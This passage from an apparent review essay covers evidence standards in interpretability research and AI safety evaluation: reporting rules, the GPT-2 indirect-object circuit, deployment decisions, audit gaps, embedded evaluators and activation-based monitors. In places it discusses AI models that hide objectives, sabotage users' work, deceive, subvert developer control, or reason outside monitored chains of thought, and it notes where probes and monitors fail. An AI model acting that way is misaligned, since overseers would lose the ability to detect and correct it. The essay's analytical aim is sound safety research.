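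Much of this takes little compute, because researchers can reuse stored activations and don't have to retrain the model. Listing the other explanations that fit is easy with two units but much harder in a large network. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that in a large network nobody knows in advance which questions would distinguish between those explanations.

### Proposed reporting rules

Lin and Liu would require authors to do five things:

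1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim in the abstract, such as activation patching.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
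5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

The idea comes from econometrics, where researchers who claim that a policy had an effect are expected to state what would have to be true for their data to show it. Economists still argue about whether the assumptions hold, but they know which assumptions are in dispute.

Some interpretability researchers would reply that they are doing engineering, and that a steering method needs no list of assumptions if it works. Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claims. That exemption seems right for a paper that reports only how often a method worked on a particular test. But engineers usually want the method to work on other inputs too, so they need some idea of when it will fail. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues add in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that somebody still has to define "steering well"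 and check that the benchmark resembles real use.

Gupta and colleagues make twelve recommendations for research on deception and other human-like misbehaviour. Many of them apply to behavioural studies as well as to claims about internal mechanisms.

| Stage of research | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Framing the behaviour | Define it in measurable terms and say what the definition excludes; declare the intended level of evidence; tie words such as "deception" to observable criteria |
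| Building the dataset | Use enough examples and runs for the claimed effect; vary the wording, topics and formats, and check for incidental differences between contrasting examples |
| Running the experiments | Check how reliable the scoring is; measure general capability; test whether results survive changes in wording, model size and settings; test other plausible explanations |
| Attributing causes | Intervene on the proposed cause; state hypotheses about mechanisms in a form that evidence could refute; match each conclusion to its level of evidence |

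For example, "the model recognised that it was being evaluated" would be a hypothesis that needs its own evidence, even if the model's behaviour suggests it.

Rules like these could discourage exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses worth testing. Gupta and colleagues ask only that authors label such work as exploratory and word their conclusions accordingly, and Méloux and colleagues exempt it from their framework. Researchers also have places to present it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) welcomed work at any stage, and the *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, include a category for promising ideas that a single paper cannot fully validate. The risk to exploratory work is therefore a good reason to label papers clearly, but the rules should still apply to papers that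 present their findings as established.

Lan and colleagues focus more on what happens after publication. They open with the dispute over how small networks combine permutations, which took a third paper to reconcile. They propose a website where researchers could post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results, and revise them at any time. Good practices that emerged there would become guidelines, which researchers could also revise.

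Lan and colleagues also want to trace each claim to the specific experiments, plots and assumptions it depends on, since an ordinary citation points only to a whole paper. For example, if a claim about a circuit depended on a patch along a learned direction, and someone later showed that the patch worked through a dormant pathway, the system would flag the claim and alert anyone following it. They also suggest calculating a probability for each claim from the evidence behind it and having humans check the result. Tracing seems useful even without these probabilities, which would depend heavily on how much weight someone gave each piece of evidence.

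Lan and colleagues respond to the concern that it is too early for standards by saying that guidelines should be minimal and revisable, and that auditors shouldn't rely on them until researchers have tried them out. Lin and Liu respond that authors already depend on assumptions when they interpret an intervention, so asking them to write these down doesn't commit the field to any one theory. This is convincing for disclosure, but much less so for fixed pass marks, such as a minimum faithfulness score, because reasonable changes to the test can change the score a lot.

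Tracing claims by hand would be laborious, but AI agents could do some of it. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reads an interpretability project, reruns its code and checks whether the results support the conclusions. They tested it on 30 projects and found at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90% of them. The agent found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers had identified, and another 51 that they had missed. Versions that could not run the code agreed with the human reviewers about 45% of the time on average, compared with over 80% for the full agent.

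AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects, and one failed check was enough for a project to count towards the 90% figure, so that figure is not an estimate for published research. In one project, the agent counted a replication as a failure even though its correlation of 0.72 was better than the original 0.66. The study is better evidence that reviewers need to run the code. But successfully rerunning an experiment shows only that the result is reproducible, and a reproducible patch can still work through the wrong pathway.

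These proposals have different aims but much in common. Lin and Liu, Gupta and colleagues, and Méloux and colleagues all want authors to say what kind of claim they are making, test it against alternatives and report how much the result depends on their choices. Joshi and colleagues similarly ask authors to specify the quantity they want to estimate, the interventions they allow and the explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. Another *Position* paper (2026), on the foundations of explainability research, offers a checklist that includes precise definitions, falsifiable claims and tests of whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour.

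They disagree more about what else a good explanation needs. Barez and colleagues would also test whether an explanation helps people predict or repair a model's behaviour, while Méloux and colleagues leave studies of what people understand out of their framework. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) compares four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and concludes that none yet meets all three standards of falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability.

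### The rules applied to one circuit

Lin and Liu sketch how their rules would apply to the claim that a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The evidence from earlier sections can add detail to their sketch.

The abstract would say that the claim is causal. It would name the strategy as path patching, supported by a test that replaces the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with their averages. The numbered section would then list at least these assumptions:

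| Assumption | Evidence | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit contains every pathway that matters | It reaches 87% of the model's average score, but removing certain sets of heads affects the circuit and the full model very differently | It is a circuit that can do most of the task, not the whole mechanism |
| Interventions do not bring idle pathways into use | False in at least one case: when researchers removed the name movers, other heads took over | The effect of removing a head is not its normal contribution |
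| The score captures the behaviour | The score compares only the two names in the sentence | The claim covers the choice between those names, not everything GPT-2 might write |
| Choosing the unrepeated name amounts to identifying the indirect object | Mentioning Mary an extra time raised the rate of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4% | The circuit tracks repetition, not grammatical role |
| Other reasonable analyses would give a similar answer | Doubtful | The authors should report a range of circuits |

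Lin and Liu recorded the paper by Wang and colleagues as having no test that could have refuted its claim. This seems harsh, since Wang and colleagues searched for the sets of heads on which their circuit would do worst, and reported large failures. However, they did not explain how those failures should change the claim.

The 87% in the first row measures what Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call behavioural faithfulness, meaning that the explanation and the model produce similar outputs. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate steps to match. Evidence about those steps comes from studying individual groups of heads, such as those that detect the repeated name, and not from the 87%.

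The evidence for the last row comes from *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026). Mahale ran automated circuit discovery on this task with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into the kind of standard statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, describing where in the network the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the next most common to a few components, mainly in late layers.

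If researchers agreed on one metric, the statements would differ less often, but they would still differ 59.4% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the parts of the statements about layers, the statements differed 27.1% of the time. Statements from random circuits of the same size differed 38.2% of the time, so the discovered circuits contain information. Without matching the sizes, Mahale would have reached the opposite conclusion, because very large random circuits include every component and so all produce the same statement.

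Mahale's study shows that an author should try several settings before describing the result as *the* circuit. It doesn't show that the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are the wrong ones, because it used automated methods, whereas they traced their circuit largely by hand. The study also covered one small model and one task, and about half of its circuits came from a single metric.

A claim that took all this into account might read: "On sentences of this form, these 26 heads can produce most of GPT-2 small's preference for the unrepeated name when we replace the other heads' outputs with their averages. Other heads can partly replace their function, and we have not ruled out other circuits." This is less impressive than saying the circuit identifies the indirect object, but most of the later findings would not contradict it.

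Authors could also fill in the same form without changing anything, writing "we assume that the circuit is complete" in every paper until the section becomes a formality. Lin and Liu think that guidance for reviewers can prevent this. Their audit gives some reason for doubt, because their two coders agreed only 57% of the time about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. Their fourth requirement is probably the best protection, since a test that might fail is harder to turn into boilerplate. But authors can also meet it by merely stating what would count against an assumption, and many would presumably do so because it takes no extra experiments.

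### Adoption by late 2026

As of late 2026, no conference, journal or laboratory appears to require identification assumptions. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still say the field needs standard evaluation protocols and reporting practices.

Some venues have adopted weaker measures. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS said that they would reject papers that downplayed or omitted significant limitations, and would evaluate papers for reproducibility. The 2026 *Call for Papers* for BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, announced a special track for reproducing established results. It encouraged authors to use controls such as random baselines, report effect sizes and test whether findings generalise to other datasets and models. This guidance comes closest to the proposals, but it applies to only one track and does not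 require these practices.

NeurIPS requires authors to complete a general *Paper Checklist*, in which they report whether the main claims match the results and whether the abstract and introduction state important assumptions and limitations. Authors could meet these requirements in an interpretability paper without stating which assumptions connect an intervention to a mechanism. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) also reminds reviewers that a "no" to some of the questions is typically not a reason for rejection. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues for stricter conditions on safety claims, including a statement of their scope, the error rate of any model used as a judge, and the reasons for any threshold.

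## How much evidence do decisions about deployment and regulation need?

Reporting rules govern what researchers can claim, but developers and regulators often have to act before those claims are settled. A result's meaning depends on how researchers obtained it, but the action it justifies also depends on the downsides of acting and of doing nothing.

Gupta and colleagues match their three levels of evidence to different decisions. Behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring a model, investigating further or disclosing the problem in the model's documentation. Evidence of downstream effects strengthens the case for restricting or regulating deployment because it shows that the behaviour has consequences. Causal-mechanistic evidence is appropriate for a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for some use) that has to hold in conditions unlike those tested.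 Gupta and colleagues call this mapping indicative because the right threshold also depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a miss.

### Acting on a claim that is probably false

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its new model would sabotage users' work. A behavioural study then produces a worrying result, which is five times as likely if the model is a saboteur as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, so the probability is now about 4.8%. Releasing a saboteur would cost 500 million dollars, and a month's delay to fix the problem would cost 10 million. If the delay would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when

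$$p \times 500 > 10, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.02$$

If the probability that the model is a saboteur is 4.8%, the expected loss from releasing it is 24 million dollars, so the developer should delay. That claim remains unproven and is probably false. The developer could accurately announce that it delayed because of a 5% risk, but not that it had discovered sabotage.

The same calculation explains much of the mapping. If monitoring that costs $100,000 would prevent the loss, it is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above 0.02%. Abandoning a model worth $400 million would require a probability above 80%.

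Better evidence can still be valuable when weak evidence is enough to act on. If a decisive test cost 1 million dollars and took a day, the developer could run it and delay only if the model was a saboteur. The expected cost would be about 1.5 million dollars, compared with 10 million for delaying without the test.

The result depends heavily on the estimated loss. If the loss were $500 billion, the threshold would be 0.002%, and the developer should have delayed even before anyone ran the study. When people disagree about losses on that scale, another behavioural study may not change anyone's decision.

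### The argument from precaution

Some researchers, including Casper and colleagues in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), worry that demands for rigour will delay action. Gupta and colleagues discuss this argument as an objection to their own position. Opponents of regulation called for more evidence on tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. The worry is greater for risks such as deception by AI systems, which are unprecedented and hard to measure, because a high standard of proof could lead regulators to neglect them.

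Gupta and colleagues reply that precaution should guide what people do under uncertainty, but that they still need to describe the uncertainty rigorously. They agree with Casper and colleagues that documentation, outside evaluation and incident reporting don't depend on settled science. But they think that presenting weak evidence as strong directs limited safety resources to the wrong problems and damages the field's credibility.

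This answers the objection for measures that impose little burden. The answer is less complete for more burdensome measures, because the mapping pairs restrictions on deployment with evidence of downstream effects, yet the developer in the example should delay on behavioural evidence alone. Gupta and colleagues can accept this, since they let the evidence threshold vary with the stakes, but a regulator who treated the mapping as a rule would make the wrong decision in the example. Regulators also have a practical reason not to wait for strong evidence before requiring disclosure, because developers hold much of the relevant evidence and regulators who wait may never get it.

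### What behavioural tests can verify for regulators

In a May 2026 position paper, Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now want assurance about properties that behavioural tests cannot verify, such as the absence of hidden objectives. They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access needed to check a claim and the access independent evaluators have. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and found none whose claims independent evaluators could fully check. Singapore's AI Verify came closest because it mostly tests specific properties, such as robustness and bias, for which Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural evidence sufficient.

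How far a model with a hidden objective can pass the same tests as a model without one depends on how well it hides the objective. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would reveal it in 1% of trials. A model with the objective would then have about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without revealing it, so a clean record would lower the probability of a hidden objective from 5% to about 0.3%. If such a model would never reveal the objective in tests, clean trials provide no evidence against it, and the probability stays at 5% however many the evaluator runs.

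The laws may not require proof that dangerous properties are absent. California's SB-53, which Seth and Sankarapu rate among the instruments with the largest gap, requires developers to publish reports on catastrophic risk and disclose critical incidents. They infer that such reports are meaningful only if developers can establish the absence of dangerous properties. But they acknowledge that a developer can comply without establishing this, and that lawmakers may have deliberately chosen to regulate procedures because nobody can verify the outcomes. They also checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal texts. Their argument is therefore strongest as a warning against treating compliance as proof of safety.

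They also compared what four outside evaluators usually produce: UK AISI and three non-governmental organisations, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI.

| Evaluator | Main evidence | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tests of capabilities and agents, and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour | Behavioural, with deeper access to some models |
| METR | The length of tasks that models can complete on their own | Behavioural, under confidentiality agreements |
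| Apollo Research | Tests for scheming and deception when goals conflict | Behavioural, plus documents |
| FAR.AI | Attacks on safeguards | Behavioural, plus some deeper access for particular tests |

None of the four routinely published reproducible internal evidence that addressed a specific regulatory claim. Seth and Sankarapu attribute this to the access developers offered, not to the evaluators' failings.

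### Would internal evidence close the gap?

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot. A developer would make a testable claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides the refusal rate, it would supply three kinds of internal evidence:

- a linear probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for the behaviour, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on new examples
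- an activation-patching result identifying components whose removal makes refusals much rarer, by at least 1.5 standard deviations
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training, not pretraining

An independent evaluator would reproduce the results in a secure computing environment to keep the weights secret. The thresholds and computing budget would be fixed beforehand, and the evaluator would publish the outcome even if the results failed to reproduce. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they describe full patching on models above about 400 billion parameters as aspirational.

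The probe threshold offers only limited reassurance. It draws on the deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95–99% of deceptive replies with a false positive rate of 1%. But these probes also flagged harmless sarcasm and recital as deceptive. Even if the false positive rate really were 1%, false alarms would be a problem when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them will flag 95 deceptive replies and 999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten will be correct.

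Seth and Sankarapu recognise the risk of replacing one kind of weak assurance with another. They reply that agreement between the three kinds of evidence is more convincing than any one of them, and that regulators should narrow their claims if the pilot fails. But if the three kinds of evidence use the same prompts and labels, all three can contain the same mistake. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that a developer might train a model to pass the probe without making it safer.

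A bigger problem is that the example concerns a behaviour the model has, while the audit gap concerns properties it should lack. Finding components that produce refusals doesn't rule out harmful help from another part of the model. A search for hidden objectives would need a method that reliably finds them in models known to have them, and even that method might miss an objective encoded differently.

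A 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective, provides some encouraging evidence. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. This comparison can't show how much the tools helped, because the successful teams also had better access. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards solving specific safety problems.

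Some decisions don't require settling what a model's objectives are. Under an approach called AI control, developers restrict and monitor a model so that the risk stays acceptable even if the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu object that this bounds risk only while the restrictions hold, and provides no information about the model itself. That is a good objection to treating control as evidence that a model has no hidden objective, but a weaker objection to using control to justify a particular deployment.

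### Who can gather the evidence

Anyone can test a public model's behaviour, and anyone with suitable computers can study the internals of a model whose weights are public. For closed models, evidence about the internals has to come from the developer or from people it gives access to.

Outside assessors often worked with much less. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access, through an interface, to the final model, a version without some safeguards, and the model's unedited chain of thought. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a final model come too late, because a misaligned model could cause harm inside the company long before its release. Such tests also miss risks that depend on the company's procedures,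 such as the risk that its monitors don't cover every use of a model.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Dmytro Sizov's report for InternetUA (2026) gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, including customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

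An earlier METR review shows why access to private evidence matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched the central estimate but gave readers little idea of the uncertainty.

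OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have narrower assignments:

| Assessor | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a further assessment of monitoring planned |
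| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training |

OpenAI may provide source code, training data, monitoring records and intermediate versions of models, depending on the assignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

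Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers how these limits affect its conclusions.

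Of the four, only Goodfire has an assignment centred on model internals. It plans to publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. These arrangements let outsiders see much more of how the two companies train and monitor models than they could in June, but they do not yet give regulators the independent, reproducible evidence about model internals that Seth and Sankarapu wanted.

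### Internal evidence in monitors

Developers also use internal evidence to monitor models as they run. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic considers this increasingly urgent because monitors that read a model's outputs and chain of thought may become less reliable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cites the safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2 (its system card), which found the model much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This finding about performance makes an innocent-looking chain of thought weaker evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that the model is hiding anything.

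Anthropic's team has made progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and these tools now support the company's production monitors. According to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Any such tool can produce a fluent translation that is wrong. Researchers can check for this with concept injection, the method used to test introspection, but a tool that correctly translates planted concepts may still mistranslate a model's own plans.

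A monitor can be useful without being reliable enough to work alone. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's outputs misses 20% of harmful actions, and another that reads its activations misses 50%. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 10%. The second monitor will also raise false alarms, but if an alarm only sends a conversation to a human reviewer, each one takes a few minutes to check. Withdrawing the model, or concluding that it had tried to deceive someone, would require much stronger evidence.
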